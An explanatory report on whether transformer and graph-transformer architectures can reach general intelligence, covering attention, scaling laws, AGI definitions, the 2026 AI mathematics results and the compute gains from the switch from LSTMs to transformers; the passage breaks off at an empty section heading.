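# Are plain transformers and graph transformers enough for general intelligence?

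## The question and the architectures

A transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. It soon displaced older designs in work with text and then spread to images, speech and molecules. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most of the leading general-purpose AI models now use it, although developers disclose little about how they build the most advanced ones. A graph transformer is a variant that takes in both a set of items and the links between them, such as the atoms in a molecule and their bonds. Researchers disagree about whether these designs are enough for general intelligence, which for now can mean an AI with the mental range of a well-educated adult.

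One side holds that transformers are still far from their limits, so more compute (the arithmetic done to train or run a model), better data and better training could bring them to general intelligence. On this view, building structure into a network by hand helps at first, but the advantage disappears with scale. The other side holds that some abilities, such as learning from experience and retaining what was learned, need a different or more specialised architecture. More compute for the same design would then bring ever smaller gains on those abilities, however good the model became at everything else.

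Architecture here means what a network's layers consist of and how they are connected. Data, training method and size are separate, and much of the disagreement is about which of them led to past progress.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens. In text a token is a word or a piece of a word; in a molecule it can be an atom. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every later step is arithmetic on those vectors.

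The central step is attention, which lets each token draw on the others. Three tables of learned numbers turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Stacked row by row, these make three matrices, Q, K and V, and the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. It is easiest to read from the inside out. QKᵀ multiplies every query with every key and so gives one score for each pair of tokens, high where the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which leaves each token with a set of positive weights that add up to one: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V then takes the average of the values with those weights, and the average updates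 the token. In "The key would not turn because it was bent", the token "it" can in this way pick up information from "key".

Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, so one can capture grammatical relations while another captures relations in meaning. A small network called the feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector, typically fourfold, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, notes that the feed-forward layer holds far more of the model's learned numbers than attention does.

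A plain transformer is a stack of these two kinds of layer, with nothing built in for a particular kind of data. Attention alone gives each token the same average however the other tokens are shuffled, so transformers usually add a position code to each token. A language model predicts the next token from the earlier ones, so it also needs a mask to keep later tokens out of the calculation. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which adds minus infinity to the score of every later token so that the softmax gives that token zero weight.

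Training sets the learned numbers, called weights or parameters. The model predicts a token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples or with rewards for good answers.

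When a trained model runs, its parameters stay fixed, so anything a user tells it is stored only in its input. The model produces one token, appends it to that input and calculates again. Reasoning models use this loop to write out a chain of thought, intermediate steps that the model reads back before it answers. This gives the network many more passes through its layers, which matters because a fixed number of layers can do only so much in one pass. Answers can therefore improve a great deal without a change in architecture. Bengio and colleagues found that the gains of 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is run, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from larger training runs.

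### Three nodes

A mathematical graph consists of nodes and the links between them. For example, in the chain A–B–C, B is linked to A and C, but A and C are not linked to each other. Let the nodes have the values 9, 3 and 0, respectively. To keep the arithmetic easy, we can assume that all the attention scores are equal and that each node becomes the weighted average of what it attends to.

| After one layer | A | B | C |
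|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Plain transformer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Message-passing network | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Graph transformer | 4.8 | 4 | 3 |

In the plain transformer, every node attends to every other, and all three end up with the overall average. A message-passing network, the older standard design for graphs, updates each node using only its own value and those of the nodes linked to it. C therefore averages 3 and 0 in the first round. A second round would carry some of A's 9 to C through B. The graph transformer in the last row also lets every node attend to every other, but it uses the links to adjust the attention scores. Here, an adjustment of −0.69 halves the weight between A and C because they aren't linked. A real model would learn the size of the adjustment.

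In *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice*, Stoll, Müller and Morris (2025) cover all three architectures with one attention formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)V, where the matrix B holds one adjustment for each pair of nodes. Setting B to zero gives plain attention, and setting it to minus infinity wherever there is no link gives message passing. A language model's mask is another choice of B, so by their account an ordinary language model is already a graph transformer on a special kind of directed graph. Other designs put the links into the position codes or run message passing alongside the attention.

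Joshi reaches the same identity starting from message passing, which has three steps: build a message from each neighbour, add the messages up, and update the node with a small network. In a transformer, attention builds the messages, the weighted average adds them up, and the feed-forward layer does the update. A transformer is thus a message-passing network on a fully connected graph, where every token is a neighbour of every other. This makes the dispute somewhat less stark, because choosing between a transformer and a graph network means choosing which pairs may exchange information and how much the designer specifies about that exchange in advance.

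*Transformers Generalize DeepSets and Can be Extended to Graphs and Hypergraphs*, a 2021 paper on attention over graphs, shows that a transformer layer can approximate a step of message passing, but not the reverse. One attention layer can make any node depend on any other, whereas message passing may need as many rounds as the graph's diameter, the number of links between its two most distant nodes. If two nodes are in disconnected parts of the graph, message passing can't make one depend on the other, however many rounds it runs.

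Full attention has its own weakness because it tends to make nodes more alike. In the table, the plain transformer's three nodes are identical after one layer, so no later layer could recover which of them started at 9. Arroyo and colleagues trace this tendency through both families of models. Graph researchers call it over-smoothing, and transformer researchers call it rank collapse. The loss is much slower in practice because real transformers have unequal attention scores and carry each token's old vector past the attention step. My toy example leaves out both.

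### Built-in assumptions

An inductive bias is an assumption about the data that a designer builds into a model instead of leaving the model to learn it. Message passing builds in the strong assumption that only linked nodes influence each other directly. The model needs fewer examples when this assumption is true, because it doesn't have to learn it, but training can't remove the assumption when it is false.

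A plain transformer has far fewer built-in assumptions. It cannot distinguish the chain A–B–C from a triangle unless its input includes the links, for instance as sentences in a prompt. Joshi thinks this does little harm at scale, and points to evidence that transformers with enough training learn the biases of graph networks, such as locality, by themselves, especially when position codes contain some information about the structure.

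*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for specialisation. It cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem, and concludes that better performance requires assumptions about the problems at hand. The theorem is sound, but it covers all possible problems, and the ones people care about share a good deal of structure. It does not settle whether a transformer's weak assumptions already fit that structure well enough. The paper also accepts the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that methods which exploit more compute tend to beat methods which rely on expert knowledge. It claims only that a system that has to fold proteins still gains from concentrating on proteins, even if its designers know little about them.

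### What more compute buys

Researchers summarise the effect of scale with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to a series of training runs. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + aC⁻ᵍ

L is the model's prediction error after training with compute C. L₀ is the part that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can be certain which word comes next in a text. The remainder, aC⁻ᵍ, is the reducible error, where a sets its overall size and the scaling exponent g sets how fast it falls as compute grows. If g were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would multiply the reducible error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, a cut of about 11%. Halving it would take roughly a million times the compute.

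A better architecture can lower a or raise g, and the two have very different effects. The table starts from a budget at which the old design has a reducible error of 100. One rival has an 11% lower a. The other has the same error as the old design at the starting budget, but its g is 0.06. The compute-equivalent gain is the old design's compute in each row divided by the compute a rival needs to reach the same error.

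| Compute, relative to start | Old design: error | Lower a: error | Lower a: gain | Higher g: error | Higher g: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 89 | 10× | 100 | 1× |
| 10 | 89 | 79 | 10× | 87 | 1.5× |
| 1,000 | 71 | 63 | 10× | 66 | 3.2× |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 45 | 10× | 44 | 10× |

Lowering a reduces the compute needed by a fixed factor, here ten, at every scale, so a developer with ten times the compute can ignore it. Raising g gives an advantage that grows with scale, so a developer who keeps the old design falls further behind with every enlargement. Raising g is therefore more valuable, but it is also hard to detect. After a tenfold increase in compute the errors are 89 and 87, a gap that careless tuning could produce or hide. Experimenters also tend to compare whole model recipes (architecture, optimiser, initialisation and training settings together), so attributing a gain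 to the architecture requires a controlled test. L measures prediction error averaged over the data, so it can fall smoothly even if a particular ability does not improve at all.

### Three senses of "enough"

An architecture may be enough in terms of representation, meaning that some setting of its parameters performs the needed computation. The diameter argument about message passing concerns representation, as does a theorem by Stoll and colleagues that the ability of a graph transformer with standard attention to tell graphs apart depends on its position codes. Such results are firm, but a proof that suitable parameters exist does not show how to find them.

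Learning also requires training to find those parameters. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) examines whether a standard transformer, given the table of a graph's links, learns to work out which nodes are connected by a path. A model that fails to learn may need different data or another training method rather than a different architecture.

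A design may be able to represent and learn what a task requires but still need too much computation if the task runs over months of accumulated experience. Attention, for example, computes a score for every pair of tokens, so 1,000 tokens need a million scores and 100,000 tokens need ten billion, in every head of every layer. Hardware also affects which designs are practical. Joshi observes that today's chips are better suited to the dense matrix multiplications of transformers, and that message-passing networks typically train orders of magnitude more slowly on these chips. So part of the transformer's lead comes from the chips available, and different chips could shrink it.

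### How new is a new architecture?

Proposals to go beyond the transformer differ in how much they would change. The mildest make small adjustments, such as using a different position encoding, adding a bias to the attention scores, or sending each token through only some of the feed-forward parameters. If such adjustments are enough for general intelligence, the transformer's defenders are essentially right.

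A larger change replaces attention in most or all layers with something that needs less compute. Hybrid models use recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from token to token, or linear attention, whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the input. The rest of the network and its training can stay the same.

The most ambitious proposals change the whole system or the training objective. Goldfeder and his co-authors, who include Yann LeCun, favour models that predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of the next token. Such a model can use a transformer as its network, so its success would be evidence against next-token training but might be little evidence against transformers. The software around a network can also keep its score well below what the network can achieve. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's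 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

### General intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's, and this report uses that definition. The paper follows a standard model of human intelligence and scores ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025.

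Those totals are now old. The breakdown by ability is more useful because both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which bears directly on architecture. Developers get around this with very long inputs, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as an inefficient substitute that fails for work lasting days or weeks. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters, which would leave most of a transformer in place. They also warn against trusting the total, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. The definition leaves out physical skill.

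The answer changes under other definitions of general intelligence. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that general intelligence requires breadth and real competence but neither perfection nor a human-like mind. By that standard, current language models already qualify, as Johnson reports in the university's account of the essay, and the transformer has been enough for some time. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

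The standard changes again if intelligence means the ability to learn. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, similarly complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first. A transformer could match an adult on every task in a fixed list and still fail by this standard if it needed vastly more examples than a person to learn the next task.

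Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the word "general" and judge systems by how fast they acquire useful skills, including skills that humans lack. They argue that not even humans are general. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They replied that time, memory and attention are always finite, and that within those limits people can do only a small fraction of the possible tasks. The same distinction applies to claims about transformers, which may concern either what the design could compute with unlimited resources or what it can be trained to learn with the resources available.

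## The mathematics results of 2026 as a test of the transformer's limits

Confidence that transformers can go much further rests partly on the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods which exploit compute beat methods built on expert knowledge, because compute keeps getting cheaper. A researcher has a roughly fixed amount of compute during any one project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the problem. A few years later, compute is far more plentiful, and a simpler program that can use it overtakes the one built on expert knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that can use almost unlimited compute.

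The pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned this into a claim about neural networks in 2020. The scaling hypothesis holds that intelligence needs only simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a huge scale. A small network with little data memorises, or picks up superficial patterns. A large one that faces hard and varied problems can't solve them that way, so training pushes it towards their real structure. In a later note Gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent", meaning that greater scale was still improving performance as before. Neither argument depends on the transformer, and both would equally favour a successor that made better use of compute.

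The view has prominent defenders today. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes that AGI has arrived and told reporters that Astra might be the model that marks its arrival, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model's strength to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and does not mention architecture. Brockman has a product to sell, but Sebastian Raschka, an independent writer on language model design, also thinks that most of the gains came from better training recipes and data.

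Mathematics is a good test of the transformer's limits because it requires long chains of exact reasoning, which critics have often thought beyond neural networks, and because other people can check the results.

### From textbook answers to open problems

The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath Tier 4 from extremely hard problems with final answers that a program can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. The next two scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the two after that from OpenAI's announcement, and the last from LLM Reference, a site that reproduces Epoch's data.

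| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | revised |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | revised |

The versions differ because Epoch AI found faults in its questions, correcting 12 and removing 7 in June 2026, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 41 of the original 48 problems. These changes can explain only part of the jump. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems, and even if all 12 corrections had turned failures into successes, it would have reached 30 out of 41, or 73%.

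Leaked answers don't seem to explain the scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the revised test.

Unlike Tier 4 problems, the Navier–Stokes problem had no known answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI showed that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

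On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several famous problems, using a new internal model considerably stronger than Astra. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message others in its group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start.

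The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that the Euler proof used totally different means, although the final Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If the allegation is true, less of the idea behind the Navier–Stokes proof was the model's own. The Euler result would not be affected in the same way, and it alone would have been remarkable a year earlier.

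In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is infeasible. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. That makes it hard to argue that such models only rearrange what people have already written.

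### What the laboratories have disclosed

These results count in favour of transformers only if the models that produced them are transformers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement gives the date training began on the internal model but does not describe its design. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning but does not name an architecture.

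The most specific information about Astra came from a leak reported by *The Information* shortly before the model's release. According to the report, part of the model uses "recurrent depth", also called looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, explains that an ordinary transformer passes a token's vector through each layer once, while a looped transformer passes it through the same block of layers several times, with the same parameters, before the model produces any text. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It has the depth of a 44-layer network and stores the parameters of only 22 layers, but it needs about as much computation as the full 44.

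*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says the leaked design reportedly resembles one that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model has two ordinary layers, then a block of four layers that loops, then two more ordinary layers. They varied the number of loops during training, so whoever runs the model can choose more loops for harder work.

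Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more details later. Raschka points out that this would fit either a looped model or an ordinary one with twice as many layers. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of looping, which comes close to confirming that Astra uses some. Raschka thinks some looping is highly likely.

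Even so, looping would be a modest change. The layers still consist of attention and feed-forward networks, and the idea goes back to a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer. Estimates of the benefit of looping vary widely. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, called SMELT, which gave both designs about the same compute per token, number of parameters and memory. Looped models then needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute. I find the stricter figure more credible as a general estimate, but it may understate the benefit for mathematics. Another study that Raschka summarises found that looping improved performance on problems with several steps, though it barely changed how many facts a model could store.

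Less is known about Anthropic's models. The architecture of Claude Mythos was unpublished as of April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The open-source project's reconstruction, also a looped transformer, is an outsider's guess. Google has published the design of its open model Gemma 4, which uses forms of attention that need fewer computing resources on long inputs. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka finds the basic transformer block still recognisable. However, Gemma 4's design does not show how Google's strongest closed model is built.

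Modified transformers most likely produced the mathematics results. If so, the design can represent and learn reasoning at the level of the best human mathematicians, at least with the right support. The results can't show that it is the best design for this, because nobody has trained a rival architecture with the same data and compute and tested it on the same problems.

### Where the gains came from

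Reinforcement learning suits mathematics unusually well because a program can check the answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. No human has to write example solutions, so developers can repeat the process on a vast scale. It changes the network's parameters but not the design of its layers. OpenAI has long trained its reasoning models this way, but it did not state in its announcement how much of Astra's improvement came from reinforcement learning, pre-training or any change in design.

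More compute at answering time also helps, up to a point. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded. The share of problems solved appeared to level off below 50%. It rose to 57% when Epoch pooled every run of every model it had tested, and Epoch estimated that it would stay under 70% no matter how many runs were added. Newer models have since solved nearly all of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, so they must have gained something that the older models lacked even with repeated runs.

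Some of that gain is inside the network. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that, without a written chain of thought, Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person very roughly 15 to 40 minutes. It does especially well on tasks where each step depends on the one before. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved almost everything in the test. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade. Either looping or better training could have produced the improvement.

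The contribution of large teams of agents is harder to isolate. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, and its executives said it cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

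Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on a far smaller budget. They chose 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and allowed $300 for each. Astra solved two of them (3%). The Navier–Stokes effort cost more than 20,000 times as much as one of these attempts. It also had a stronger model and researchers who redirected the agents as they went, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra agents contributed. A proper test would give the same model the same number of tokens with and without messages between agents. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include such a test.

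Mathematicians had worked on the problem for about 90 years, and no one knows how much thought a better network would have needed. The huge token count therefore doesn't show that the architecture needs brute force to make up for its defects.

After the agents had found their argument, Astra spent 17 more hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The translation removed reasonable doubt about the proof, but the main idea already existed. In other settings, proof checkers can also help find proofs, by rejecting false steps during the search or by providing rewards in training.

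The results fit Sutton's prediction well, since they relied on both learning (through reinforcement learning) and search (through a team of agents). They also show that much of a modern AI system lies outside the network.

### Is it still a neural network?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, sees such systems as evidence for his position. He argues that neural networks learn well from examples but apply exact rules unreliably, and that AI therefore needs to combine them with symbolic software. A Python interpreter applies the same rule to every number, however unfamiliar, and Lean rejects any proof step that doesn't follow. Neither learned to do this from data. On this argument, a transformer that relies on them is part of a "neurosymbolic" system, and its successes don't show that a neural network is enough.

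The argument is strong here because models can use Python on FrontierMath, and the Navier–Stokes agents could run code throughout. Scores earned with such tools measure the whole system, not just the transformer.

Defenders of transformers can reply that Python and proof checkers were available for decades without solving a Millennium problem, and that the new element is the network that selects which programs to write and which ideas to pursue. They can also compare the network to a mathematician, who has the same kind of brain with or without a computer. Networks can also create their own symbols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, while exploring the test's unfamiliar environments, wrote down their mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had invented.

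Much of the disagreement comes from leaving the claim unspecified. Marcus has a good case that the strongest mathematical systems are hybrids, but that doesn't mean the transformer inside them must be replaced, since a general intelligence may use a calculator. His argument would bear more directly on architecture if a model failed at simple things without its tools, and there is now some evidence on whether this happens.

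### Failures on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models without tools on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, which is strong evidence that they can handle simple tasks without outside software.

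Consistency was lower, averaging 86% across the five best models. To measure it, the researchers arranged the questions in 136 families of four close variants and put each question to each model six times. They then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right in four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. A single wrong answer in the six tries at one variant cuts the score for the whole family to at most a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries avoid the mistake.

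If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get sixteen answers right in a row only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is 86%, which means that the models answer most questions reliably and repeatedly fail on a few.

The results look worse for AI than they are, for two reasons. First, a question was included only if at least one model got it wrong during development, so the failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general. Second, people also made mistakes. Individual testers, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, got 90.8% of the original questions right, and all four testers succeeded on just 86 of the 136. Because the testers were four different people, this doesn't measure how consistent one person is, but it gives little reason to call 86% subhuman.

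Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Part of that share reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them include an image. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

A likely reason is that a separate network, the vision encoder, first turns the picture into vectors, and the language model reasons only about those. If the vectors leave out the steam above a mug, the language model can't recover it by writing out more reasoning. In the largest Gemma 4 model, the encoder has about 550 million of the 31 billion parameters, less than 2%.

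More reasoning won't remove this limit, and vision is one of the ten abilities in the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. But the limit may not be one of transformers. Vision encoders are usually transformers too, and a larger encoder, sharper images or better training data might be enough to remove it. The gap between what a model can do at least once and what it does every time was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least. Some combination of size, training and design has therefore already removed most of the problem in the best models, but so many designs are undisclosed that we can't tell which of the three mattered most.

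## From recurrent networks to transformers: what one change of architecture gained

The designs of recurrent networks and the original transformer are public, unlike those of the newest models, so researchers can train them side by side on the same text. The switch from recurrent networks to transformers is also the clearest case so far of a change in architecture having a very large effect.

### How an LSTM reads a text

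The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was a leading design for text before the transformer. It is a recurrent network: it reads one token at a time and carries a state, a list of numbers of fixed length, from each token to the next. The main part of the state is a memory, c. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, use a version with this update:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)zₜ

The network calculates the new content, zₜ, from the current token and its own previous output. The forget gate, fₜ, holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry in the memory. A value of 1 keeps the old entry and a value of 0 overwrites it. Another gate controls how much of the memory goes into the output. This output helps set the gates at the next token.

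Information in such a memory tends to fade with distance. If the gate for an entry is always 0.99, 37% of the original value remains after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. The network can hold the gate at 1, but then the entry can't take in anything new. The error signal that adjusts the parameters during learning also tends to fade, because it travels back through the same chain of steps. Attention connects any two tokens directly, so in a transformer the signal crosses any distance in one step.

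An LSTM is also slow to train, because it must calculate the memory at token 999 before the memory at token 1,000. During training, a transformer has the whole text available, so it can process all the tokens at once with a few large matrix multiplications, which suit today's chips. It loses this advantage when it generates text, because it produces one token at a time.

### An estimate from published results

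Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much all improvements in method, including the transformer, had saved. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data, publication date and prediction error on standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law with the date built in:

L = A·N⁻ᵅ·e⁻ᵖᵗ + B·D⁻ᵝ·e⁻ʳᵗ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The rates p and r measure how fast the error falls from year to year when size and data stay the same. According to the fit, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that makes a 22,000-fold gain. (Later work usually dates the figure from 2012, when the data begin.)

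Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that size. They estimated that the transformer itself contributed a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. But their formula let the transformer lower the error only by a fixed percentage, so they could not have detected a better scaling exponent.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, pointed out that the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, which would distort the estimate. In a later Epoch AI newsletter, one of the original paper's authors accepted that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

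### Retraining the old designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the old methods directly, beginning with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part at a time. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with its older version, retrained the model and measured the extra compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

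| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling vectors before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position codes instead of the original ones | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the non-linear function | 1.17× |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

These gains do not multiply. Excluding the optimiser, the separate gains from the newer components would multiply to 3.55-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues put all the older versions back at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold. They attribute this to the parts of a design fitting one another, so that an old part does worse in a new network than in its original one. Claims about individual components therefore need some discounting, especially because the papers that introduced them usually reported larger gains than later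 comparisons did.

The main experiment compared three designs: an LSTM with settings from the best pre-transformer work, a transformer with 2017-style components, and a modern transformer. The transformers ranged from about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs went up to about 20 million. All three designs were trained on the same web text, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. The fitted scaling exponents were as follows.

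| Design | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

Nearly all the improvement came with the switch to transformers, and the later components hardly changed the exponent. In the experiment, the modern transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM also grew as the target loss fell. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss.

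The gain widens because the two designs have different exponents. They match when their reducible errors are equal, so the LSTM's compute has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. When the transformer's compute grows 10-fold, the LSTM's must grow 24-fold to match it, so the gain grows 2.4-fold. Because the gain changes with compute, Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where a new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

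### Where the 3,360-fold gain comes from

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute budget of 2023, about 10²² operations on their trend line, and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The contributions to this gain multiply, so their shares have to be compared on a log scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer | 352× | 72% |
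| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two account for 88%. "Everything else" includes the newer components and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only some of the feed-forward parameters. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models, and used an estimate from the literature of about a twofold gain.

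The better balance of data and model size has nothing to do with architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, that data and size should grow about equally. Under the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues used, Kaplan's rule for 10²² operations gives a model of about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens, while the Chinchilla optimum is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. The Chinchilla balance lowers the reducible error from 0.54 to 0.45, and a developer using Kaplan's rule would need more than three times the compute to reach the lower error.

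The two rules perform almost equally at 10²⁰ operations, so the mistake was hard to see in small experiments. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) confirms earlier findings that a major part of the disagreement depends on whether model size includes the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into vectors. The table's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, so leaving it out distorted the trend and caused much of the mistake.

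### How one switch can look like steady progress

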